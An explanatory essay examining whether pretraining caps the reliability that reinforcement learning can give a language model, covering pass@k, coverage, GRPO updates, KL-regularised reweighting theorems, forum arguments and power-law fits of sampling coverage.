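# Does Pretraining Limit How Reliable Reinforcement Learning Can Make a Language Model?

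## The argument and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Developers build it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the internet. Everything after that is post-training, which may include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the examples. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, add a stage of reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues give the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning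 Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

That last method (RL from here on) needs tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. The model makes a batch of complete attempts, called rollouts, at a task. The program scores them, and a training step makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the pure form of the method, nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it learns only from its own attempts.

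If RL can only make a model do more often what it already did occasionally, then pretraining limits how reliable the model can become. At some point, further gains in reliability would require better pretraining.

### One task, before and after training

A model might solve a task in 3 of 100 attempts before RL and in 95 of 100 afterwards. The base model is the model that the RL run starts from. It may have had only pretraining, or fine-tuning and distillation as well. The difference matters because a model that has imitated a stronger model's solutions may have gained abilities that its own pretraining did not give it.

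Researchers describe the change using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k | Trained model, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | 60% |
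| 100 | 95% | almost 100% | 0.6% |

With about 100 attempts, and someone to pick out the right one, the base model does as well as the trained model does with one. In this sense, RL "only" turned pass@100 into pass@1. A 95% success rate is still far from dependable, because the trained model has only a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, as the last column shows.

Reliability means the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over the tasks a system is meant to do. People count it in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The trained model in the example has about 1.3 nines.

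Coverage is how much probability a model gives to correct solutions, and researchers estimate it from pass@k at a large k. Support, a related term from statistics, is the set of outputs to which the model gives any probability above zero. For a language model, that set contains nearly every possible text, including correct proofs of theorems nobody has proved, so it is more useful to talk about effective support, which is what one can find within a stated number of samples. With 1,000 samples, a task the model solves 3% of the time is well within effective support, but a task it solves once in a billion attempts is not. Sharpening is the shift of probability toward solutions the model could already produce, as when its success rate on a task rises from 3% to 95%.

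### Why each nine matters

The best-known account of how much work each nine takes comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called progress in self-driving a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled a flawless demonstration drive in a Waymo car around 2014. He thought his team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years or so there, with more still to go.

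The nines matter for autonomous work because errors compound. Suppose a job has fifty steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and no one is there to catch mistakes. At 90% reliability per step, the whole job succeeds about once in 200 tries. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95%. Karpathy thinks production software, like driving, needs high reliability, since one careless change can leak the personal data of millions of people. Patel put the human standard for driving at about one mistake every seven years, and an agent that writes code all day would produce seven years' worth of output in far less time.

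Patel also objected that self-driving developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which language models now already have. Karpathy was only partly persuaded. The idea that each additional nine of reliability takes equal work is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it doesn't specify what the work is. Karpathy spoke of "pockets of behavior that need patching", which could as easily mean more RL on more situations as a larger pretraining run.

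### The premises

The argument that pretraining limits reliability runs as follows.

1. RL changes a model only through attempts that the model itself samples, by making the successful ones more likely.
2. If the model never samples a success at a task, training on that task has nothing to reinforce.
3. So RL cannot raise single-attempt success, over a set of tasks, above the share that the base model solves when it gets many attempts.
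4. So once RL has made the model dependable on everything the base model covers, a further nine needs wider coverage.
5. Coverage comes from pretraining, so the scale of pretraining sets the pace at which nines arrive.

Premise 1 accurately describes reinforcement learning in its pure form. It no longer applies when developers mix in demonstrations, hints or a stronger model's solutions, as they often do.

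Premise 2 is true by logic alone, provided that the reward is all-or-nothing. In common RL algorithms, the update depends on how an attempt scored relative to others in its batch, so if all of them fail, there is no difference in scores to learn from. At a 3% success rate, 39% of batches of sixteen contain at least one success. At one in a million, fewer than two batches in 100,000 do. In the same interview, Karpathy described an agent he worked on at OpenAI, years before today's language models, that was meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It got nowhere because random clicking almost never earned a reward. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, and they do learn. This is good evidence that RL needs a competent start, but it compares pretraining with no pretraining, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ten times more pretraining.

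Logic alone does not establish premise 3. The samples in an RL run come from the current model, which after a thousand updates is different from the base model. Success on easy tasks may carry over to harder ones that the base model never solved. For example, if a task has twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. Training the model on the steps, or on shorter versions of the task, can make success on the whole task routine. Defenders of the limit reply that this raises the limit without removing it, since each step must still be within the base model's reach. They may be right, but how high the limit is, and whether anyone is near it, are then empirical questions.

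If premise 3 is true, premise 4 follows by arithmetic. Suppose the base model solves 990 of 1,000 tasks at least occasionally and never solves the other 10. RL that perfected all 990 would stop at 99%, or two nines. A third nine requires solving 999 tasks, so at least 9 of the other 10 would have to become solvable.

Premise 5 is entirely empirical. It assumes that pretraining is the main source of coverage, but fine-tuning, distillation, better data or longer reasoning per attempt might also widen it. It also assumes that RL has already used up most of the available coverage.

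Premises 1 to 3 together make up the ceiling claim, which is that RL cannot make a model reliable at tasks its base model never solves within a feasible number of samples. The pace claim goes further and concludes that how fast developers can add nines of reliability therefore depends on pretraining scale. The pace claim could be false even if the ceiling claim is true. If today's base models can sometimes solve far more tasks than RL has so far made reliable, developers could add nines for years without changing pretraining.

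### Who argues it

The ceiling claim has academic support. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) trace the observation behind it to 2024 work by Shao and colleagues, who found that training with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, improved pass@1 but left pass@k unchanged at larger k. Yue and colleagues then systematically compared base and RL-trained models and found that, given enough attempts, the base models overtook their trained versions. Yang Yue told The Decoder, an AI news site, that RL "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve".

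Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the forum LessWrong, turned this into an argument about reliability in a 2025 discussion of the paper. He was answering another commenter's thought experiment, in which a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time and an RL-trained version does so 99.98% of the time. Even if the trained model always fails on the same sums, the base model needs about 20 attempts to catch up. If the task is instead ten such additions, all of which must be right, the base model's chance falls to 0.35 to the tenth power, or about 0.003% (the comment mistakenly gave 0.0003%), while the trained model still succeeds 99.8% of the time. The base model then needs some 220,000 attempts to catch up. So the number of attempts base models need, which the commenter put at 50 to 400 in the paper, depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

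Nesov replied that the interesting quantity is the success rate at which the pass@k curves for the base model and its RL-trained version meet. The crossover point is the k where they meet, together with that success rate. He read the paper's plots as showing that this point hardly moves for a given task, whichever RL algorithm one uses and however long one trains. If that holds in general, a short RL run is enough to find the ceiling. On the ten additions, RL would then be unlikely ever to reach 99.8% in a single attempt unless the base model had already exceeded 99.8% at its crossover with a lightly trained version.

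A model's pass@1 cannot exceed its own pass@k, so by definition the lightly trained model's single-attempt success rate is at or below the crossover. The claim that a heavily trained model will also stay below it is an extrapolation from one set of experiments. On a single task with independent attempts, a model with a higher success rate stays ahead at every k, as in the table above. The curves can cross only over a collection of tasks, when training has raised the odds of success on some and lowered them on others. A crossover is therefore evidence that RL reduced the model's success on some tasks, but a model can lose some rare solutions while gaining new ones.

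Nesov himself thought the crossover probably depends on things developers can change, such as the strength of the pretrained model, the size and relevance of the set of training tasks, and perhaps the reasoning budget per attempt. Only the first of these comes from pretraining. His comment supports a ceiling for a given setup much better than it supports the pace claim.

Other participants doubted that the experiments supported so general a conclusion. One objected that the RL runs lasted only hundreds of steps, while OpenAI had evidently put far more compute into its reasoning model o3. Another pointed to competition programming, where o3 with 50 submissions beat its predecessor o1 with 10,000. The reply was that o3 presumably started from a different and better base model. If each trained model's curve meets its base model's at around 200 attempts, then 10,000 attempts by o1 might solve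 only as many problems as about 400 by its base model, and 50 by o3 as many as about 100 by its own. The gap in attempts would then shrink from 200-fold to fourfold, which a somewhat better base model could explain. This argument assumes the disputed result, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the base models.

In a second LessWrong thread, *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning*, a commenter gives the shortest version of the reliability argument, which is that base models are not yet reliable at crucial capabilities even with about 400 attempts, so their RL-trained variants will not become reliable either. The commenter contrasts this with AlphaZero, the program that mastered board games by playing against itself, which had no comparable limit in sight. (In self-play one side usually wins, so there is nearly always a reward to learn from.) Another participant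 asked why this should count against RL, since for most work the first answer is the one that matters, and reliably getting it right looks like the essence of good reasoning. That seems correct for a user, but the ceiling matters to someone who wants to know how long the improvement can go on.

The pace claim has fewer explicit defenders. Some forum participants describe the rapid growth of RL in 2025 as a one-time boost on top of a trend that pretraining drives. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested combining reasoning with "a much bigger model" from pretraining, which fits the claim but also fits the weaker view that both stages help. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, a forecast from 2025, describes a different limit on the pace of RL, the growth of total training compute. If compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few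 months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. RL would then slow down regardless of what the base model covers.

### What would count against each claim

A counterexample to the ceiling claim needs a base model that fails at a task in every one of a large, stated number of attempts. After RL from that same model, without demonstrations or a stronger model's solutions, the trained model must succeed on most single attempts at fresh tasks of the same kind. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and RL can learn from successes that rare. *MATH-Beyond* provides high-school-level problems for testing this, selected because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail on them even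 when sampled many times. Two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters also did poorly on these problems at pass@1024, so the benchmark's initial results did not include a counterexample.

Nesov's version can be tested more directly by measuring the crossover after a short RL run, continuing to train, and checking whether single-attempt success ever rises above that level. How strongly a positive result would count against the ceiling depends on the task, because defenders of the ceiling already grant that on sufficiently simple problems RL can teach a model things its base could not do at all. They doubt that it can do so on problems that are harder to break into rewarded pieces.

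The best test of the pace claim is to run more RL on the same base model. If the failure rate keeps falling tenfold, over a broad set of tasks and with no sign of levelling off, then pretraining scale does not set the pace. It would also count against the claim if two base models with equal pretraining compute but different data or fine-tuning had failure rates that differed by orders of magnitude after identical RL. A new commercial model that is more reliable than the last one doesn't settle either claim, because its developer may have changed both the pretraining and the RL.

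## What proofs say about the limits of reward-based training

Some researchers have tried to prove that pretraining limits what RL can achieve, based on how rewards change a model. Their proofs explain why a base model's rare successes matter so much. But they don't show that RL is limited to tasks the base model can already solve, mainly because most of them assume the model learns each task separately.

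### One GRPO update

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. In RL, a system's policy is the probability that it takes each possible action, so a language model's policy is the probability that it produces each possible text.

1. The current model writes a group of rollouts, for example sixteen.
2. A checker gives each rollout a reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm works out each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
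4. A training step adjusts the model's weights. It pushes up the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes down those in rollouts with a negative one. The larger the advantage, the harder the push.
5. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, often 20%. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the base model.

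If one rollout in sixteen succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. If eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. A rare success therefore gets much more weight in the update than a common one, which helps RL learn solutions that the base model seldom finds.

If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then contributes nothing to the update for that prompt, even if one attempt made only one mistake. The drift penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model back toward the reference. Some recipes discard these groups and sample other prompts instead.

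The same thing happens when all sixteen attempts succeed. At a 99.9% success rate, 98% of groups contain no failure and so provide no training signal. Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes longer to train, even on tasks that the base model covers completely, and more pretraining wouldn't remove the problem.

Although a failed group contributes nothing to the weight update, the other prompts in the same batch change the same weights, so the model's chance of solving the failed prompt can still rise or fall.

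### Where training would end up

Mathematicians can also study where training would end if it ran perfectly. In the standard version of the problem, the goal is to maximize the model's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities are from the base model's. It is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained probability to the base probability. A larger β penalizes the model more for moving away from the base model.

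This problem has an exact solution. Write q(y|x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The best policy is

π(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive it with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for finding an optimum under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives log(π/q) = R/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

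The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response with a base probability of zero stays at zero. With all-or-nothing rewards, every correct response to a prompt gets the same factor, and the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

Raising a success rate from 3% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by 614, which requires a β of about 0.156. The table shows the effect of the same β on tasks that the base model solves less often, and the β that would bring each task to 95%.

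| Base success rate | Average attempts to find one success | Success rate with β = 0.156 | β needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 95% | 0.156 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 38% | 0.102 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.06% | 0.060 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 0.00006% | 0.042 |

With a fixed β, rare solutions stay rare, but a modest reduction in β is enough to make them common. To reach the same success rate, a task that the base model solves once in a million attempts needs a penalty only 2.6 times weaker than the 3% task does. As the penalty approaches zero, the formula's result approaches the base model restricted to its correct responses, which means 100% success on any task with a base success rate above zero. The obstacle, shown in the second column, is that a real run has to sample a success before it can reinforce it, while the formula counts the reward of every possible response,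 including those nobody has ever sampled.

Developers can also reset the reference model periodically during training, as the ProRL recipe does. In the idealised problem, each reset to the current model allows the odds of success to grow by the same factor again. Two rounds at β = 0.156 would multiply the odds by about 377,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million success rate to 27%. A model can therefore end up far from the original base even if a penalty keeps it close to its reference at every stage.

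Li and Liu use the formula to explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly during RL. Suppose a correct response is a thousand times less likely than a popular wrong one. The correct response becomes more likely than the wrong one once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, which means β is below about 0.145. Near that threshold, a small decrease in β changes which of the two the model gives more often, so a benchmark score can jump even though the model could already produce the correct response.

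The ideal solution also conflicts with one of the main findings behind the ceiling claim. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this exact reweighting can't lower expected pass@k at any k, because it raises the chance of success on every question where success was possible but not certain. The crossovers that Yue and colleagues found can only occur if RL made the model worse at some tasks, so actual RL must be doing something that the formula leaves out. The formula therefore explains the crossovers poorly, even though people often cite both in support of the same ceiling.

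### Exact zeros and small probabilities

Early versions of the paper by Wu and colleagues included a theorem that looks like the purest form of the ceiling claim. If the base model gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, it never samples that solution, so the solution never contributes to an update. According to the proof, its probability is therefore still zero after the update. By the same argument at every step, RL can never reach any solution outside the base model's support. The theorem thus implies that the trained model can't solve a task that the base model can't, even with unlimited attempts.

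The theorem's starting condition never holds for a real language model. The model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every possible output has a probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out anything a real model could write.

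The proof has a second weakness. Its argument works for a lookup table with a separate entry for each response, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its outputs. An update can therefore change the probability of a solution that contributed nothing to that update.

To get around the softmax problem, Wu and colleagues set a small threshold, ε, and treat anything less likely than ε as out of reach in practice, which is a version of effective support. The theorem for exact zeros doesn't automatically apply here, since a probability just below ε needs only a small increase to cross it. An early version of their paper tried to close this gap by bounding how fast a small probability can grow when updates penalise failed attempts. Under this bound, after K updates with step size η, a solution T tokens long can be at most exp(2ηTK) times as likely as it was at the start.

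For a 1,000-token solution, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.00001, the limit allows the solution's probability to grow by a factor of e^20, or about 500 million. A solution that began at one in a billion could end up with a probability of nearly a half. This increase is still treated as negligible in the proof, because a fixed multiple of a small enough number is still small. That is true if ε shrinks toward zero while the training run stays the same length. But in practice the sampling budget fixes ε, and a long enough run can increase the probability by more than any fixed multiple.

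Another early bound covered a single update that leaves the model's KL divergence from its base at no more than δ. It contained the term √(2δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 0.5, so from that point on the bound permits any probability. Because δ applies to whole responses, which can run to thousands of tokens, a model can reach 0.5 with only a small change per token.

The current version of the paper no longer contains the support theorems. It also contradicts an earlier theorem that reward reweighting always makes a model's outputs less varied. Whether RL narrows the outputs depends on the model's starting probabilities. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. Multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine makes the split 50–50, so the outputs become more varied. Multiplying the odds by nine again makes the right answer 90% likely, and the outputs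 become less varied.

The remaining result is weaker but more useful. Wu and colleagues now count a question as accessible if the model's total probability of answering it correctly exceeds ε, and they show that ideal reweighting can raise new questions above that threshold. Counting questions makes more sense than counting individual solutions, because under the older definition nearly every long solution would be inaccessible, even for problems the model reliably gets right. For example, a particular 1,000-token solution in which each token has a 90% chance has an overall probability of about 10^−46.

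Even 8,192 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate that RL can use. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on that rate, at 95% confidence, at 0.037%, or about one success in 2,700 attempts. At that rate, an RL run that samples rollouts in groups of sixteen would need about 170 groups, on average, to produce its first success.

A training run can also spread its attempts over many questions. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and the base model solves each of them once in 100,000 attempts on average. If each question were tested with 8,192 attempts, about 92% of them would show no success. But a single training pass with sixteen rollouts per question makes 160,000 attempts and produces one or two successes on average. The run makes almost no progress if these successes only help the model with the questions on which they occurred. If they also help with the other questions, the model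 has started to learn a skill that tests of the base model would mostly have missed.

### What coverage can predict

The idea that RL works better when the base model already has good solutions within reach doesn't depend on exact zeros. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make it precise and connect it to pretraining. They define the coverage profile of a model π̂, relative to some better distribution of responses π, as

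Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where one draws a prompt x from the task and then a response y from π. In other words, the profile is the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than they should be. Despite the name, a lower number is better. In the simplest case, each prompt has a single right response, which π always gives. Cov_1,000 is then the share of prompts on which the model has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of giving that response. If it is 2%, the model can find the right response on most of the other 98% within a few thousand attempts.

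Chen and colleagues prove that this number determines how well Best-of-N works, a method that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a number of samples proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of π's success rate by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work well. The proof doesn't extend to RL. Unlike RL, Best-of-N never updates the model, so it can't use a success on one prompt to improve on another. For RL methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", citing experiments by Yue and colleagues.

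The results that link coverage with pretraining depend on two assumptions. The pretraining data must contain good responses to the task at some minimum rate, and some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the data distribution exactly. Suppose the data contain a correct response 10% of the time, and the model's coverage profile relative to the data at N/10 is ε. Best-of-N with about N samples then has an error of about 10ε. A model can therefore inherit coverage from its data, but the theory doesn't apply to tasks for which the data contain nothing useful.

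Developers normally judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. For a fixed set of data, cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence between the data and the model only by a constant. Both are averages, while coverage depends on the tail, so a model's cross-entropy can improve while its coverage gets worse.

Two hypothetical models show how. Model A makes every good response e^2, or about 7.4, times less likely than it is in the data, so its KL divergence is 2. Model B matches the data on 90% of good responses but makes the other 10% about 22,000 times less likely. Its KL divergence is 1, so it has the better cross-entropy. But in 1,000 attempts, A can find essentially everything the data distribution can find in about 135 attempts, while B will almost never find the 10% of good responses it makes too unlikely.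 A would therefore be the better starting point for using RL to make a model reliable.

Chen and colleagues observed a similar split when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

Cross-entropy gives some guarantee, because Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e) for N above e. But the guarantee quickly becomes useless as responses get longer, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing an error of at most 10% then takes on the order of e^100 samples, which is more than 10^43. Chen and colleagues show that KL divergence can grow with length even for a simple class of models. With n training examples and responses of length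 H, there is always some data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least one in four.

Their main theorem is that coverage avoids this problem. A model trained by maximum likelihood, the objective of next-token prediction, can reach a good coverage profile with far fewer examples than it needs to reach a good cross-entropy, and the number doesn't grow needlessly with response length. Coverage also improves faster at larger N. In the graph task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to problem length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

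A coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses shows how a model can have good coverage despite an infinite KL divergence. After 500 tosses, there is a 61% chance that no heads have come up. In that case, a model that fits the data exactly gives heads a probability of zero, which makes its KL divergence from the real coin infinite. But its coverage profile is only 0.1%, because it is wrong only about the tosses that come up heads. That is excellent for most purposes, but if a system had to handle the rare outcome, missing it would limit the system to 99.9% reliability.

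The theorem supports the view that pretraining supplies what later stages need, but gives less support to the idea that progress depends mainly on pretraining scale. Chen and colleagues list several ways to improve coverage without a larger model or more data. For a simplified type of language model, they show that coverage worsens with sequence length under ordinary gradient descent, and that rescaling the gradients during training prevents this. They also propose choosing between saved copies of a model with a tournament designed around coverage instead of by cross-entropy. At least in theory, two developers with the same pretraining budget could end up with base models that RL can improve by very different amounts.

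Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi come closer to RL itself in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2025 paper that shares an author with *The Coverage Principle*. They study algorithms that can use a base model only by sampling from it. In their setting, a learner can succeed with few scored examples even if the base model's coverage is poor, but poor coverage sets a minimum on the computing time it needs. A better base model therefore reduces the computation needed for exploration, and an algorithm with more computing time can get further with the same base model.

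### When learning carries over

Deriving the ceiling claim from any of these theorems requires an assumption about how learning on one prompt affects the others. The reweighting formula treats each prompt as a separate problem, so it can't represent a model getting better at algebra by practising addition. The early theorem about exact zeros treats even different responses to the same prompt as separate. Best-of-N involves no learning, so it can't represent improvement across prompts either.

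In the simplified models that Chen and colleagues study, all prompts share one set of parameters, and the probability of the next token depends on those parameters combined with features of the text so far. An update on one prompt therefore changes the probabilities on every prompt with overlapping features. But the theorems about these models concern how pretraining produces coverage, not what happens to coverage once RL begins. Foster and colleagues' lower limit on computing time also holds when prompts share parameters, so it deserves more weight than the results that treat prompts separately. However, it applies to the hardest problems in their class and not necessarily to typical ones.

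*Post-Training with Policy Gradients: Optimality and the Base Model Barrier* (2026) proves lower bounds on how many samples a learner needs and how many mistakes it makes. Policy gradients are the family of methods that includes GRPO. One of the proofs sorts prompts into four groups. In two of them, the candidate answers differ only in their first few tokens, so there are few of them. In the other two, any sequence of the full length is a candidate, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The proof then uses the number of times a prompt has already appeared to limit what the learner can know about it.

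In such a construction, earlier success on other prompts doesn't help. The construction is a legitimate way to prove that no method can do well on every conceivable problem. It also describes some real tasks, such as recalling unrelated facts, where knowing one person's birthday doesn't help you work out another's. Mathematics and programming are different because thousands of problems use the same few hundred techniques.

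RL on an easy task can make a related hard task trainable. Suppose the two tasks depend on the same skill, so that whatever multiplies the odds of success on the easy task multiplies them equally on the hard one. The base model solves the easy task 3% of the time and the hard one once in 5 million attempts. If RL trained on the hard task alone, using groups of sixteen attempts, almost no group would contain a success. But if RL on the easy task raises its success rate from 3% to 99.9%, the odds grow about 32,000-fold, and the model then solves the hard task 0.64% of the time. About one group in ten now contains a success, so RL can train on the hard task directly.

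The model learned the hard task by RL alone, even though the task was outside the base model's effective support by any ordinary test. Each GRPO update followed the algorithm's rules, and groups in which every attempt failed gave the model nothing to learn from. However, the assumption that the two tasks share everything is generous. If the hard task needs an idea that the easy one doesn't, practice on the easy one may not help much, and the theorems can't be used to predict which case applies.

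Shared weights can also hurt performance. An update that favours short, direct solutions may help on most prompts but hurt on the few where only a long, roundabout solution works. This could plausibly explain the losses that the reweighting formula can't produce, though noisy updates and unreliable checkers could cause some of them too. Since shared weights can make a model better than its base on some tasks and worse on others, the net effect has to be measured experimentally.

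### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Li and Liu think the debate has focused too much on whether RL is more powerful than supervised fine-tuning. They propose asking instead whether a method makes accessible behaviour more frequent (elicitation) or brings new behaviour within reach (creation). They call the behaviour within reach "accessible support", which depends on the base model, how it is sampled, the test of success and the computing budget.

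Li and Liu present the argument in terms of free energy, a quantity from physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder. In their version, high reward corresponds to low energy, and the KL penalty replaces the disorder term by keeping the model's outputs spread out as they were in the base model. The reweighting formula then gives the policy that minimises free energy. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same form if responses more common in the demonstrations than in the base model are treated as having low energy. Li and Liu describe the physics as an organising principle. It adds no new theorem, but it makes clear that reward-based training and supervised fine-tuning can be doing the same kind of reweighting.

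The proofs cover four cases. In the first, the base model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training makes it more consistent. In the second, good responses are rare but appear with enough sampling, and RL can make them common. Both of these count as elicitation, even when benchmark scores rise sharply. In the third, the task needs a long chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never reaches the end. In the fourth, the base model gives the desired behaviour zero probability, so RL has nothing to reweight. Since a softmax model never assigns exactly zero, this last case is best read as a limit that very unlikely behaviours approach.

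Li and Liu argue that reward alone isn't enough for the long chains and that the model has to generate its attempts differently. A search procedure can keep several partial solutions and extend the promising ones. A checker can reward useful steps before the final answer. Tools and interaction with an environment can supply information the model doesn't have. RL can be part of such a system, but in their view new solutions come from the search, the tools or the added information.

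When RL outperforms fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, the reason may only be that RL had better examples, since a checker selected rare successes for it. Li and Liu suggest a fairer comparison, in which the fine-tuned model also trains on successes that a checker or search procedure has selected. They also warn against assuming that fine-tuning can only elicit abilities the model already has, since the demonstrations may come from a stronger model.

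The distinction between creation and elicitation is helpful, but like effective support, it depends on the number of samples. If the base model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, the same RL run could count as creation with a budget of 100 attempts and as elicitation with a budget of 10,000.

The case of the easy and hard tasks also counts against the view that new behaviours must come from something beyond reward. In that case, RL brought a task within reach without search, tools or outside solutions. This doesn't refute Li and Liu, who limit their reweighting account to updates that stay close to the base model, but it suggests that practice on related tasks belongs on their list of remedies for behaviours out of reach. Even without that addition, the list gives the pace claim little support. It includes stronger pretraining alongside additional data and different architectures, and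 nothing in the theory gives stronger pretraining priority over the others.

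## How much coverage each added nine would need

Suppose that nothing a model learns on one task helps it with another. Suppose also that RL makes the model perfect at every task the base model solves at least once in K attempts, and leaves it unable to solve the rest. The trained model's reliability then equals the base model's pass@K. If the ceiling claim is right, RL can do no better than this, so 99.9% reliability requires a base model that solves at least 999 of every 1,000 tasks within K attempts.

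K depends on how much the developer spends. A run that visits each task 100 times, with 16 rollouts per visit, makes 1,600 attempts per task. More rollouts would cover more tasks, but how many more depends on how the tasks vary in difficulty.

### Why the last few tasks need so many attempts

If each attempt at a task has a 3% chance of success, every 76 attempts cut the chance that none succeeds by a factor of ten. If all tasks were this hard, each added nine of coverage would need only 76 more attempts per task.

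Tasks in real sets vary in difficulty. After K attempts, most of the tasks still unsolved have a success rate below roughly 1/K, so the uncovered share depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the uncovered share is 1/(K + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%, so each added nine takes about ten times as many attempts. If more of the tasks have success rates near zero, each added nine takes more than ten times as many.

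Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the uncovered share falls as K^−b for large K if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means more tasks have tiny success rates. Each added nine cuts the uncovered share tenfold, which requires multiplying K by 10^(1/b). That is 10 times as many attempts if b is 1, 100 times if b is 0.5, and about 2,150 times if b is 0.3.

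This power law isn't inevitable. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the uncovered share falls faster than any power of K if very hard tasks are rare enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce content that its developer tried to prevent. On Llama 3 8B, every test prompt worked within the sampling budget, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would allow.

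### What the measured exponents imply

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of open models. These included the Pythia family, whose models have had only pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula −log(pass@k) = a·k^−b to the Pythia results on 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of maths problems. When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the uncovered share. The table gives some of their exponents, followed by calculations from the fitted curves.

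| Pythia model (parameters) | Fitted b | Increase in K per further nine (calculated) | K for 90% coverage (calculated) | K for 99% (calculated) | K for 99.9% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 143,000-fold | 5 billion | 9 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 3,700-fold | 2.6 million | 11 billion | 44 trillion |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 1,500-fold | 280,000 | 480 million | 730 billion |
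| 12 billion | 0.370 | 500-fold | 20,000 | 11 million | 5.9 billion |

If the bound holds, adding nines to these models through extra sampling takes a very large number of attempts, and a larger base model greatly reduces that number. Going from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters cuts the attempts needed for 90% coverage by a factor of 14, and those needed for 99.9% by a factor of about 120. The pace claim depends on this kind of relationship.

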